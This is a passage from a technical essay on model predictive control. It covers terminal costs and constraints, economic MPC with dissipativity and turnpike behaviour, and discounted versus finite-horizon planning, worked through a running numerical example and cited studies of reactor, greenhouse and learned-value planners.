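David Mayne, one of the four theorists who set out the standard framework in 2000, published a defense of terminal conditions in 2013. He argued for a terminal cost together with an explicit or implicit terminal constraint, and maintained that designers can't meet certain requirements without such a constraint. Because he accepted implicit constraints, the disagreement is narrower than a choice between terminal conditions and a long horizon. In the proof by Boccia and colleagues, a long horizon works because every plan ends in a safe neighborhood of the target, which amounts to an implicit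 terminal constraint.

Grüne argues that leaving out terminal conditions simplifies the optimisation problem and makes a moving target easier to follow. Grüne also finds terminal constraints particularly awkward for systems with infinitely many state variables, such as the temperature at every point of a rod. Boccia and colleagues argue that terminal conditions can be hard to construct and may considerably reduce the range of starting states the controller can handle. For example, the two-step planner that had to end within 0.66 rejected x = 0.95, although it could have recovered from there. Schurig and colleagues add that a terminal cost makes it much harder to say how far the closed loop is from the optimum.

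The argument from simplicity is strongest when the engineer doesn't need a proof. A proof requires bounding the growth constants, which can take as much work as designing a terminal cost. In Schulze Darup and Cannon's example, the two tasks were the same, and the resulting horizon was more than 20 times as long. At a given horizon, leaving out the terminal constraint often lets the planner succeed from more starting states, but the range of states that the engineer can prove safe may be much smaller.

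In industrial practice, long horizons without terminal conditions work on many plants, but this is weaker evidence about plants that nobody has tested. The four water tanks are slow and stable on their own, yet a 14-step planner failed to hold their levels.

The proofs also differ in what they require of the solver. With terminal conditions, the closed loop is stable as long as each new plan's cost is no higher than that of the extended old plan. The formula for α assumes that the solver finds the true optimum, because it relies on Bellman's principle at every step of the plan. Grüne notes that the formula can be modified for approximate solutions. The weaker requirement is a good reason to keep the terminal conditions when the plant is nonlinear and the solver often runs out of time.

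## What if the goal is economic performance rather than a set point?

In the systems so far, the designer picks a target and then a stage cost that penalises distance from it. The owner of a plant usually cares about something else, such as the energy bill or the amount of product. Economic MPC uses that quantity directly as the stage cost and specifies no target. The best steady state is then the one with the lowest stage cost among all the states in which a constant action can hold the system.

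Suppose x in the running example, x+ = 2x + u, is the balance of a fund that doubles every period, and a negative u is a withdrawal. Let the stage cost be x² + 10u² + 22u. A withdrawal brings in 22 per unit, less a cost that rises with its square, and managing the balance or debt costs x². To keep the balance constant, the owner must withdraw what the fund gains, so u = −x and the stage cost is 11x² − 22x. The lowest value is −11, at x = 1, which is a profit of 11 per period.

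The earlier stability proofs assumed that the stage cost is lowest at the target, which is not true here. A withdrawal of 1.1 from a balance of 1 earns 11.1, slightly more than the steady profit, but leaves only 0.9 in the fund. A planner with N = 1 and no terminal cost withdraws 1.1 every time. The balance goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, −0.5 and −2.1, and the debt keeps growing.

### Turnpikes and the run-down at the end

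A planner with a longer horizon has a reason to maintain the fund, but only until the end of its plan. Here is the optimal 15-step plan from a balance of 3, with no terminal conditions.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned balance | 3 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.51 | −2.13 |

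The plan approaches the best steady state, stays close to it, and then empties the fund and borrows, because neither savings nor debts count after step 15. A 30-step plan would begin and end much the same way but spend longer near 1.

Economists call this the turnpike property, after the toll roads that drivers join for the middle part of a long journey. *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* (Faulwasser and Zanon, 2020) traces early observations of it to John von Neumann in the 1930s and 1940s.

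A controller with a moving horizon never carries out the end of its plan, so it does not run the fund down as planned, though it would at a real deadline. But the planned run-down also affects the earlier steps, including the first, which the controller does carry out.

### Dissipativity and storage functions

To analyse such a controller, control theorists convert the economic problem into a set-point problem. The conversion requires a property called strict dissipativity. Let ℓ̄ be the stage cost at the best steady state. The system is strictly dissipative if there is a function of the state, S, for which

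S(f(x, u)) − S(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ̄ − α,

where α is zero at the best steady state and grows with the distance of x and u from it. S is called the storage function, and it must have a lower bound.

The system can perform better than at its best steady state only by using up something it has stored. Because S has a lower bound, the store eventually runs out, and the term α means that any departure from the steady state also wastes something. The idea goes back to Jan Willems in 1971 and 1972. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) credits the rise of economic MPC with renewing interest in turnpikes and connecting them to dissipativity.

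For the fund, S(x) = 2x works as long as there is a limit on debt. Now define a new stage cost, which theorists call the rotated cost:

L(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) − ℓ̄ + S(x) − S(f(x, u)).

Substituting the numbers gives L = (x − 1)² + 10(u + 1)². This is the stage cost of the running example, with the target moved from 0 to 1. It is zero at the best steady state and positive everywhere else, as the earlier stability proofs require.

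When we add up L over a plan, every storage term cancels except the first and the last. The total economic cost of the plan is therefore

the sum of L over the plan + S(x(N)) + a constant that no action can change.

The economic planner thus chooses the same actions as a set-point planner that uses L and the terminal cost S(x(N)). In the fund, this hidden terminal cost is 2x(N). It adds 2 for every unit left at the end, so the planner runs the fund down.

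Köhler and colleagues report that, apart from some technical conditions, strict dissipativity is equivalent to three other properties: no other way of running the system outperforms the best steady state, optimal plans have a turnpike at that state, and economic MPC with suitable terminal conditions converges to it. If such a controller does not settle, the plant may therefore perform better economically when it keeps moving than at any steady state.

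### Ending every plan at the best steady state

One way to prevent the run-down is to require every plan to end at the best steady state. If the system is strictly dissipative, the closed loop then converges to that state from any starting state where the first planning problem has a solution.

Even without dissipativity, the long-run average cost is at most ℓ̄, the stage cost at the steady state. Köhler and colleagues credit this result to Angeli and others in 2012. The proof removes the completed step from the old plan and adds one at the steady state. The new optimal cost is therefore at most the old one, minus the stage cost just incurred, plus ℓ̄. If the long-run average cost exceeded ℓ̄, the optimal cost would fall without limit, which is impossible when the states, actions and costs are all bounded.

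This guarantee covers plants whose best operation is not steady. In a building, the electricity price and the outdoor temperature follow a daily cycle, so the cheapest heating schedule does too. The designer can calculate the best 24-hour cycle in advance and require each plan to end on it. The average cost is then no higher than the cycle's. Köhler and colleagues warn against letting the planner choose a new cycle each time it plans. Each cycle may be cheap, but the controller follows only a small part of it, so the actual cost can be arbitrarily high compared with the cost of those cycles.

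A terminal constraint also has the drawback familiar from set-point problems, that a short plan may be unable to reach the required state.

### What happens without terminal conditions

If the designer uses neither a terminal constraint nor a terminal cost, the closed loop usually settles near the best steady state but not on it. Theorists call this practical stability. The next table shows where the fund settles at each horizon.

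| Horizon N | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance | Diverges | −0.35 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| Profit per period | – | −9.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 10.99 | 11.00 |

From N = 6 onwards, each extra step in the horizon roughly halves the distance to 1. At N = 4 the closed loop is stable in the sense that it converges, but it converges to a permanent debt. Every period, the owner pays in 0.35 to keep the debt from growing and loses 9.2, even though every plan is optimal over its four periods.

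The general result, which Faulwasser and Zanon summarise, requires strict dissipativity and a system that can reach the best steady state exponentially fast from every start considered. If the horizon N is long enough, the state then ends up in a neighborhood of the best steady state. Under further continuity conditions, the size of this neighborhood goes to zero as N grows. Faulwasser and Zanon caution that it can be quite large when the horizon is short.

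Zanon and Faulwasser (2018), in *Economic MPC without terminal constraints*, prove that economic MPC without terminal conditions can't make the best steady state stable, and that ordinary set-point MPC outperforms it on average in such cases. A set-point planner that aims at a balance of 1, using the rotated cost L, reaches it exactly when N is at least 4 and earns 11 per period. The planner that maximises profit directly earns 10 at N = 5. Any advantage from maximising profit directly would have to come from the periods before the fund settles, when a set-point planner ignores the actual costs. Those periods may matter more than the difference in profit after settling if disturbances keep a plant away from its steady state.

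### Pricing what is left at the end

Zanon and Faulwasser's remedy is a linear terminal cost that credits whatever remains at the end at its shadow price, the value of one extra unit when the system runs at its best steady state. In the fund, a withdrawal of w earns a profit of 22w − 10w². At w = 1, withdrawing slightly more earns 22 − 20 = 2 per extra unit, so the shadow price is 2. The terminal cost is therefore −2x(N), a credit of 2 for every unit left in the fund.

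This credit cancels the hidden charge of 2x(N), leaving the rotated cost with no terminal cost, which is the set-point problem from earlier sections. With N = 4, the balance converges to 1, and its distance from 1 is multiplied by 0.845 at each step, as before. With N = 3, it still diverges, because a set-point planner needs at least four steps in this system. To use a shorter horizon, the designer can add a quadratic term such as 31.32(x − 1)², which makes even N = 1 optimal when the balance and withdrawals are unconstrained.

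The general theorem has the same structure. Given strict dissipativity and some regularity conditions, the linear terminal cost makes the closed loop converge exponentially to the best steady state once the horizon is long enough. The designer doesn't need to add a terminal constraint or know the storage function. The coefficient in the terminal cost is the Lagrange multiplier on the requirement that the state stay constant, which the designer gets from calculating the best steady state.

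Faulwasser and Zanon explain the mechanism through the value that an optimal plan implicitly assigns, at each step, to one more unit of the state. Each value depends on the one after it. To stay at the best steady state, the plan must assign the shadow price at every step. With no terminal cost, the value at the last step is zero. The values at earlier steps get closer to the shadow price but never reach it, so even the first action is slightly wrong. There are exceptions, such as problems in which long plans reach the best steady state exactly.

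Even a rough price helps a great deal. If the designer of the fund's controller sets the price at 1.9 instead of the exact 2, the hidden charge falls from 2 to 0.1, and the gap at N = 5 shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.015. Alamir and Pannocchia (2021) object that such schemes still require either a sufficiently long horizon or a solution to the steady-state problem, which economic MPC was supposed to avoid. Faulwasser and Zanon (2020) had noted that earlier results don't require the designer to know the price in advance.

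### A chemical reactor

Faulwasser and Zanon compare the three designs on a simulated reactor that turns substance A into product B. The controller sets the flow u between 0 and 20. Faster flow brings in more A but washes both substances out sooner. The stage cost is −2ux_B + 0.5u + 0.1(u − 12)², where x_B is the concentration of B and the first term represents revenue from the B that leaves the reactor. At the best steady state, the flow is 12, both concentrations are 0.5, and the profit is 6 per step. The shadow prices are 100 for A and 200 for B.

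With N = 1 and no terminal conditions, the planner at this steady state raises the flow to 14.5, because its objective counts the income from the product flushed out but not the effect of the weaker mixture left behind. The reactor settles at a flow of 14.1 with x_B = 0.46, where the profit is about 5.5 per step. As the horizon grows, the distance from the best steady state stays below 0.076 × e^(−0.29N), or about 0.004 at N = 10.

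When the planner has to end at the best steady state, it needs a horizon of N = 7 to handle all the starting states that Faulwasser and Zanon consider feasible. With the shadow prices as its terminal cost, it converges exactly to that state with N = 1. At the steady state, the lost value of the contents then exactly offsets the extra income from a faster flow, so the planner leaves the flow at 12. This reactor is small and well-behaved, and one step will not be enough for every plant, as the fund example shows.

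### An objective that leaves out the state

A linear terminal cost is not enough when the stage cost gives the planner no reason to control the state. Grüne and Zanon study the running example with the stage cost u², which penalizes only control effort. The best steady state is x = 0 with u = 0, and its shadow price is zero. As with the stage cost 10u² earlier, a planner without terminal conditions applies no control at any horizon, and the state doubles at every step.

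This problem has a storage function, S(x) = −x², but the function has no lower bound. Grüne and Zanon call such problems strictly pre-dissipative. The rotated cost, x² + 2(x + u)², penalises every deviation. However, the hidden terminal cost is −x(N)², which rewards ending far from zero. That reward grows without limit and cancels the penalties along the way.

We now add a tiny terminal cost, 0.01x². If the cost of the remaining steps is P times the square of the next state, the best action moves the state from x to 2x/(1 + P). One step earlier in the plan, P becomes 4P/(1 + P).

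| Horizon N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.529 | 1.38 | 2.32 |
| Factor per step | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The state converges to zero for horizons of N = 5 or longer. A small weight is enough because an uncontrolled state doubles at each step, so its square at the end of the plan quadruples with each step added to the horizon. Even a weight of one millionth stabilises the system once N reaches 12. Grüne and Zanon point out that any positive weight works here, but a weight of zero never does.

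Bellman's equation for this stage cost has two solutions of the form Px², with P = 0 and P = 3. P stays at 0 without a terminal cost, but approaches 3 as N grows if the terminal weight is positive. The controller then approaches u = −1.5x, which halves the state at every step. From x = 1 its total effort is about 3, while applying no control takes no effort, so stabilisation only increases the total stage cost. In earlier examples the terminal cost approximated costs that the system would incur after the horizon. Here those costs can be zero, and the terminal cost introduces a goal that the stage cost lacks.

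Grüne and Zanon prove a general theorem for nonlinear systems about the sum of the terminal cost F and the storage function S. If F + S is bounded below and the planner's optimal cost satisfies certain bounds, the closed loop settles in a neighborhood of the best steady state when the horizon N is long enough. As N grows, the neighborhood shrinks and the theorem covers more starting states. If F + S is also zero at the steady state and never negative, and the planner's optimal cost is at most a fixed multiple of the rotated stage cost, the closed loop converges to the steady state exactly.

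The condition makes sense because −S(x) is an upper bound on how much the system can gain while moving from the steady state to x, compared with staying put. If F adds less than that at x, some plan that leaves the steady state may have a lower total cost than staying there. Grüne and Zanon suspect that a condition of this kind is necessary as well as sufficient, but leave the general proof open.

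Their second example has the dynamics x+ = 2x + x³ + 1 + u and the same stage cost, u². Its best steady state is at about −0.68. Without a terminal cost, the closed loop is unstable. The terminal cost 2x² keeps the closed loop near the steady state, and closer with N = 5 than with N = 3, but a gap remains because 2x² is lowest at x = 0. A quadratic terminal cost that is lowest at −0.68 removes the gap at N = 3, apart from rounding errors. The designer therefore has to get the slope of the terminal cost right at the steady state, but has a lot of freedom in how steeply it rises further away.

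### Why limits on the state are a weaker remedy

A designer could instead restrict the state to between −M and M. The storage function −x² has a lower bound on this interval, so the general result for strictly dissipative problems applies. Grüne and Zanon simulate x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u², N = 5 and no terminal cost, for M = 1, 2 and 3. The state no longer diverges, but it settles away from zero, and farther away for larger M.

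This happens because the optimal plan lets the state drift outwards, using just enough effort to stay inside the limit until the last constrained step. If the limit applies to the states x(0) to x(4), the closed loop settles at 8M/43, or about 0.19M, where the plan's first action exactly holds the state in place. With N = 10, it settles at about 0.006M.

An operator who needs a wide permitted range must therefore accept a larger error or a longer horizon. Grüne and Zanon add that the designer may not know the operating range beforehand. A terminal cost avoids both problems, since 0.01x² brings the state all the way to zero without limiting its range.

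### A greenhouse planned one hour ahead

Tomatoes take 40 to 60 days to develop, but a greenhouse's heating, lamps and vents need new settings every few minutes. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) control a simulated greenhouse with 27 state variables and six inputs. The model is so slow to compute that they limit the planner to looking an hour ahead, in 12 steps of five minutes. The planner maximizes the revenue from fruit growth minus the costs of heating, electricity and carbon dioxide, with penalties when the climate leaves the permitted range.

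Earlier researchers tackled this problem with something close to a shadow price. They solved a simplified model for the whole season once and used the resulting value of crop growth in a planner that looked only hours ahead. Van Laatum and colleagues expect that approach to be hard to compute for a model as large as theirs. They instead train a policy by reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0.995 per step, which corresponds to looking about 16 hours ahead. The combined controller then works as follows:

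1. It simulates what the policy would do over the next hour.
2. It optimises its own one-hour plan, which must end close to where the policy's plan ends and pays a small penalty for any difference.
3. It compares the two plans on the one-hour objective and applies the first action of the better one.

Van Laatum and colleagues tested the combined controller on 25 single days of weather that were not used to train the policy. It beat the planner and the policy on every day. After penalties, its objective was on average €0.156 per square metre per day higher than that of the one-hour planner alone and €0.048 higher than that of the policy alone.

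The one-hour planner earned €0.063 per square metre from fruit, while the other two controllers each earned €0.222. Van Laatum and colleagues suggest that it may have closed the screens to save on operating costs and so kept out light the crop needed. The combined controller earned the same revenue as the policy but spent 27 per cent less on heating and 12 per cent less on lighting, and it broke the humidity limit less.

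It is less clear that the good performance came from the terminal conditions. When van Laatum and colleagues removed parts of the controller one at a time, removing the terminal cost or the terminal constraint made almost no difference, while removing the comparison in step 3 lowered the objective from 0.196 to 0.172. They ran this test only on the day they had used to train a specialised policy, and they expect the terminal conditions to matter more in unfamiliar weather.

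The comparison in step 3 also shows that the solver often missed the best plan. The policy's plan is always permitted and incurs no terminal penalty, so a solver that found the true optimum could never do worse on the one-hour objective. Yet for much of the daytime, the policy's plan scored better than the solver's. Van Laatum and colleagues had set loose tolerances to keep the computation manageable, and they acknowledge that the solver may have stopped before reaching even a local optimum. Part of the improvement over the one-hour planner may therefore come from correcting poor solutions rather than from looking further ahead.

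The simulations also assumed perfect weather forecasts and complete knowledge of the greenhouse's state, and each covered one day. The crop model counts sugars as yield as soon as they go to the fruit, leaving out the weeks the fruit takes to develop. With a real crop the reward would come much later, and even a policy that looks 16 hours ahead might be too short-sighted.

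## What changes if the horizon is a fixed deadline or a discount factor?

In the greenhouse, the planner counted the next hour in full and ignored everything after it, while the learned policy counted all later steps but gave each one slightly less weight than the one before. A third way to limit how much the future counts is to set an end date, so that the planner has fewer steps left each time it plans again. All three make a planner short-sighted, but they can lead to very different behavior even when the first plan is the same.

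### One plan, two outcomes

In the running example, x+ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + 10u², a planner with N = 4 and no terminal cost starts from x = 1. The table shows the states it plans and the states the system goes through.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at step 0 | 1 | 0.845 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 4.20 | |
| Moving horizon: plan made at step 1 | | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.976 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
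| Moving horizon: closed loop | 1 | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.603 | 0.510 | 0.431 |
| Fixed deadline: closed loop | 1 | 0.845 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 4.20 | ended |

The first plan's action at step 1 is −0.54. The planner with a moving horizon again plans four steps ahead, so it applies −0.98 instead. The planner with a fixed deadline has three steps left. By Bellman's principle, its best plan for those steps is the rest of the first plan, so it applies −0.54 and the state ends at 4.20.

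Over the four steps, the fixed-deadline planner has a total cost of 24.1 and the moving-horizon planner 37.1. If the process stops at step 4, the fixed-deadline planner has done better. Stability doesn't matter for such a process, as with the batch processes mentioned earlier. This cost function doesn't account for whether 4.20 is an acceptable final state.

A later deadline postpones the growth, but the state still grows during the last three steps, however late the deadline is. With ten steps, the plan has the turnpike shape, with the state falling to 0.014 by step 7 and then rising to 0.07.

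This causes trouble if the process continues and someone sets a new deadline each time the old one expires. With four-step periods, the state grows by a factor of 4.2 per period, from 1 to 4.2, 17.6 and 74. Each period must last at least seven steps for the state to shrink from one period to the next, although a moving horizon of four steps is enough.

### Which planners keep to their plans

A planner is time-consistent if it never has a reason to change its plan when events unfold as predicted. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that a planner is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, whenever it replans, the weights it gives to the remaining dates are its old weights all multiplied by the same number.

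With N = 4, the first plan gives steps 1 to 4 the weights 1, 1, 1 and 0, because the state at step 4 carries no cost. One step later, a moving horizon gives them 1, 1, 1 and 1. No single number turns the first list into the second, so the planner may change its mind. A fixed deadline leaves the weights as they were. Exponential discounting, which weights a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, divides all the remaining weights by γ at each step, so their proportions stay the same. (From here on, γ is the discount factor, not one of the growth constants γ_K.)

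If the weights depend only on how far ahead a date is, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent scheme. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. It follows from the test because each step further ahead must multiply the weight by the same ratio, γ. Setting γ = 1 weights all future steps equally.

Changing the plan keeps the state near zero in the running example, but in an example from Lattimore and Hutter it prevents the agent from ever collecting a reward. The agent can collect only once, and the reward keeps growing while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. With a moving horizon of two steps, the agent first plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At the second step, it can get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it changes its plan and waits again. The same happens at every later step.

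An agent with a fixed deadline of ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10/11. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, as it planned from the start. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which is a moving horizon. They add that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, because few games have this kind of reward structure.

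A planner could also account for its own future changes of plan. Lattimore and Hutter analyse this case with game theory and prove that a rational policy exists. In the running example with N = 2, the ordinary planner assumes that it will do nothing at the next step, and the state grows by 82 per cent per step. Suppose the planner instead predicts that it will replan and apply −1.246 times the next state. It then expects the next step to cost 1 + 10 × 1.246² ≈ 16.5 times the square of that state. Given that cost, its best action now is also −1.246 times the current state, so the prediction is correct. The state shrinks to 0.754 times its value at each step, with the same two-step horizon and no terminal cost.

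If the terminal cost equals V∞, the infinite-horizon value function, the planner never changes its plan, as in the earlier example with F = 31.32x². With other stabilising terminal costs, it still revises its plan somewhat. For example, with F = 100x² and N = 2, the first plan goes to 0.42 and then 0.08, but the closed loop goes to 0.42 and then 0.18.

### How a discounted plan can diverge

Because a discounted planner keeps to its plan, replanning can't rescue it. If the plan lets the state diverge, the state diverges.

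Suppose the planner in the running example minimises the discounted cost over an infinite future, with no limits on u. Its value function has the form Px², and Bellman's equation becomes

Px² = minimum over u of [ x² + 10u² + γP(2x + u)² ].

This is the earlier calculation with γP in place of P on the right-hand side. The next state is 20x/(10 + γP), and P = 1 + 40γP/(10 + γP). The state shrinks only if γP is greater than 10. When γP = 10, P = 1 + 400/20 = 21, so γ = 10/21, or about 0.476. Since γP rises with γ, the optimal controller is unstable for every smaller discount factor.

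At γ = 0.4, for instance, the state grows by 18 per cent per step. Its square grows by 39 per cent, but the discount cuts the weight by 60 per cent, so each step adds 0.56 times as much to the discounted cost as the one before. The discounted cost is therefore finite, at 17.4x², even though the undiscounted cost is infinite.

*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) explains this by rescaling the state. If we multiply the state and action k steps ahead by the square root of γᵏ, the discounted problem becomes an undiscounted one for the less unstable system x+ = √γ(2x + u). The optimal controller stabilises this rescaled system, but the original state can still grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step.

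Reinforcement learning researchers often treat a discount factor γ as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, as in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026). The next table compares the two kinds of horizon in the running example.

| Discount factor | 1/(1 − γ) | Factor per step, discounting | Factor per step, moving horizon of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
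| 0.5 | 2 | 0.954 | 1.82 |
| 0.667 | 3 | 0.722 | 1.37 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.643 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.603 | 0.586 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.484 |

Discounting does much better at short horizon lengths because it never drops a cost entirely. With γ = 0.5, a cost ten steps ahead has a weight of about one thousandth, but without control the squared state grows about a millionfold by then, so the weighted cost is still huge. A moving horizon of two steps leaves it out. At longer lengths the moving horizon does better, because it gives full weight to all the steps that matter.

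Under discounting, slow growth is more dangerous than fast growth because it requires a higher discount factor. If the state in the example grew by 10 per cent per step and the weight on effort were 1,000, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.90. If the state doubles each step, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough, however heavy the weight on effort. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the related point that exponential discounting only appears to avoid an arbitrary horizon, since for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one.

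### A condition that guarantees stability

For most systems there is no formula for the optimal controller, so control theorists look for a condition that they can check from bounds. Write V for the discounted value function and x+ for the next state under the optimal action u. Bellman's equation says that V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV(x+). Rearranging it gives

V(x+) − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x, u) ]/γ.

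With a discount factor γ, the remaining costs count for more after each step because they are one step closer. The term (1 − γ)V(x) measures that increase, so V falls only if the stage cost just incurred is larger than this term.

Gaitsgory and colleagues assume that V(x) is at most C times the cheapest stage cost at x, for some number C. The stage cost just paid is then at least V(x)/C. It exceeds the interest if 1/C is greater than 1 − γ, or equivalently if

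C < 1/(1 − γ).

V then falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function. An engineer can check the condition without knowing V, because the cost of any workable sequence of actions gives an upper bound on it. C has the same role as the growth constants for long horizons. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015) draw this comparison for continuous-time systems in an earlier paper, also called *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*: a system that can only be brought back at high cost needs a long horizon or a discount factor close to 1.

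In the running example, the lowest stage cost is x², so C is P. The condition P < 1/(1 − γ) holds only when γ is above 30/31 (about 0.968), and P is 31 at that threshold. The guarantee therefore requires an effective horizon of 31 steps, although 1.9 steps are enough.

The gap arises because the condition leaves out the controller's effort. If we use the actual stage cost instead of the lowest one, the result is exact in this example. At γ = 10/21, the interest is (11/21) × 21x² = 11x², which equals the stage cost of holding the state in place.

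Even this version can be too strict when there is more than one state variable. For an unstable system with two state variables, Gaitsgory and colleagues' first condition guarantees stability for discount factors of 0.846 and above, and the version with the actual stage cost guarantees it for 0.334 and above. The closed loop is in fact stable from 0.312. Just below 0.334, V rises from some states, but the system still converges.

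### More concern for the future can make things worse

A higher discount factor always helps in the running example, but not in every system. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two state variables. The system is stable without control, and it remains stable with a discount factor below 0.02, where the controller does very little. Between 0.02 and 0.12 the optimal controller destabilises it, and above 0.12 the closed loop is stable again. The chain of six masses behaved similarly when its horizon grew from three steps to four.

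For this system, the condition with the actual stage cost guarantees stability only for discount factors of at least 0.97. De Brusse and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is sufficient, and it covers discount factors from 0.30. In the running example, the weaker condition gives the exact threshold of 10/21. They also give a necessary and sufficient test, which adds a correction term to V.

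Rewards can produce the same kind of reversal without unstable dynamics. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and a path that gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. It takes the path only if its discount factor is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, while above it the later loss cancels too much of the gain. A designer who tests two discount factors therefore can't assume that behavior at the values between them will fall between the two results.

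If a designer has to keep a low discount factor, de Brusse and colleagues show how to search for a stabilising controller whose discounted cost is close to the optimum. In the running example at γ = 0.4, the controller u = −1.05x shrinks the state by 5 per cent per step, and its discounted cost is only 8 per cent above the optimum.

### Nonlinear systems and economic costs

For nonlinear systems the guarantees are often weaker. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the system can be controlled and that one can tell from its stage costs whether the state is far from the target. The designer chooses a range of starting states and a neighborhood of the target. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the system moves from anywhere in that range into that neighborhood. It may not converge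 to the target itself unless stronger assumptions hold.

*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) uses strict dissipativity to prove a similar result for economic costs. The paper includes a simulation of a chemical reactor in which the goal is to maximize the output of one substance. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reactor settles within about 0.001 (in scaled units) of the best steady state. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it settles visibly further away.

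One example is the system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u², where the state must stay between −1 and 1. With a moving horizon of five steps and no terminal cost, the state settled away from zero. Under discounting, the optimal controller multiplies the state by 1/(2γ) at each step, so the state converges to zero whenever γ is above 0.5. The results differ because the discounted problem has an infinite horizon, so the limit on the state never stops applying and the planner can't let the state drift at the end.

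Discounting can also keep a system at a costlier steady state than it could reach. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (Grüne and Krügel, 2021) studies problems with several steady states, where staying at a nearby one may have a lower discounted cost than moving to a less costly one. Suppose a plant costs 1 per step to run, and a single payment of 5 would reduce that cost to zero from then on. Staying has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), so the planner pays only if γ is above 0.8. A planner with a moving horizon of N steps pays only if N is above 5, and one with a fixed deadline pays only if more than five steps remain.

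### Discounting over a moving horizon

Many planners both discount the future and ignore everything past a cut-off. For this case, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control*, prove a stability result that depends on both the discount factor and the horizon length. In the running example with no terminal cost, the shortest stabilising horizon is 4 steps for γ = 0.9, 5 for 0.8, 6 for 0.6 and 9 for 0.5. For γ below 10/21, no horizon is long enough. A designer who uses both a discount factor and a cut-off therefore has to choose them together. Such a planner is also no longer time-consistent, because its cut-off moves forward each time it replans.

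### Charging for lack of progress

A different stage cost can remove the dependence on the discount factor. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a control Lyapunov function W that some controller can reduce by at least a fraction λ at every step. Their stage cost is a multiple of W, plus a penalty whenever W falls by less than that fraction. The known controller never incurs the penalty, and its later costs shrink geometrically. The value function is therefore at most

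C = 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ))

times the cheapest stage cost. This is below 1/(1 − γ) for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so the earlier condition always holds.

The method works because it penalizes poor progress immediately, so even a very short-sighted planner has a reason to correct a deviation. It also leaves out the penalty on effort that caused the problem in the running example. Designers add such a penalty when they train robots, and Olkin and colleagues prove stability for a version that includes it. They used the method to train a humanoid robot to walk, but their proofs apply to the optimal policy, which training may only approximate.

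### Several solutions to one equation

A system that learns its value function by trying to satisfy Bellman's equation faces another problem. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) shows that the equation can have many solutions when the state is continuous. For a linear system with n state variables and quadratic costs, there are typically at least "2n choose n" solutions, which is 184,756 for ten variables. Without discounting, only one of them gives a stable closed loop.

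The equation in the running example has two solutions, P = 31.32 and P = −0.32. We rejected the second earlier because a sum of squares can't be negative. A controller based on it multiplies the state by 2.07 at each step, which drives it away from zero. With discounting, at most one solution is stabilising, and there may be none. At γ = 0.4, controllers based on the two solutions multiply the state by 1.18 and 2.12 at each step, so neither solution is stabilising.

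A neural network that You and colleagues trained on a linear system with two state variables satisfied the undiscounted Bellman equation almost perfectly, but it had learned an unstable solution, and the state diverged. A small error in Bellman's equation therefore doesn't show that a learned controller is stable. To prevent this, they built a network whose output is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Any solution of that form is a Lyapunov function when there is no discounting, but not necessarily when there is, because a discounted value function can have that form and still rise along the closed loop, as it does at γ = 0.4.

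## How well do terminal costs work when they are learned?

Nobody can calculate V∞ for a walking robot or a truck in traffic, so designers of AI planners usually train a neural network to estimate it from experience. One danger is that a network can satisfy Bellman's equation almost perfectly and still drive the state away from its target, as the network in You et al. did. But a planner depends less on the network than a controller that relies on it alone, because the planner works out the first few steps itself and uses the learned value only for what comes after them.

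The approach became famous through games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its search looked some moves ahead, and a neural network estimated the chances of winning from the positions where the search stopped. MuZero (2020) also learned a model of the game. TD-MPC (2022) and TD-MPC2 (2024), by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, applied the idea to continuous movements, such as those of a robot's joints, and used an MPC planner instead of the tree search.

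### One planning step

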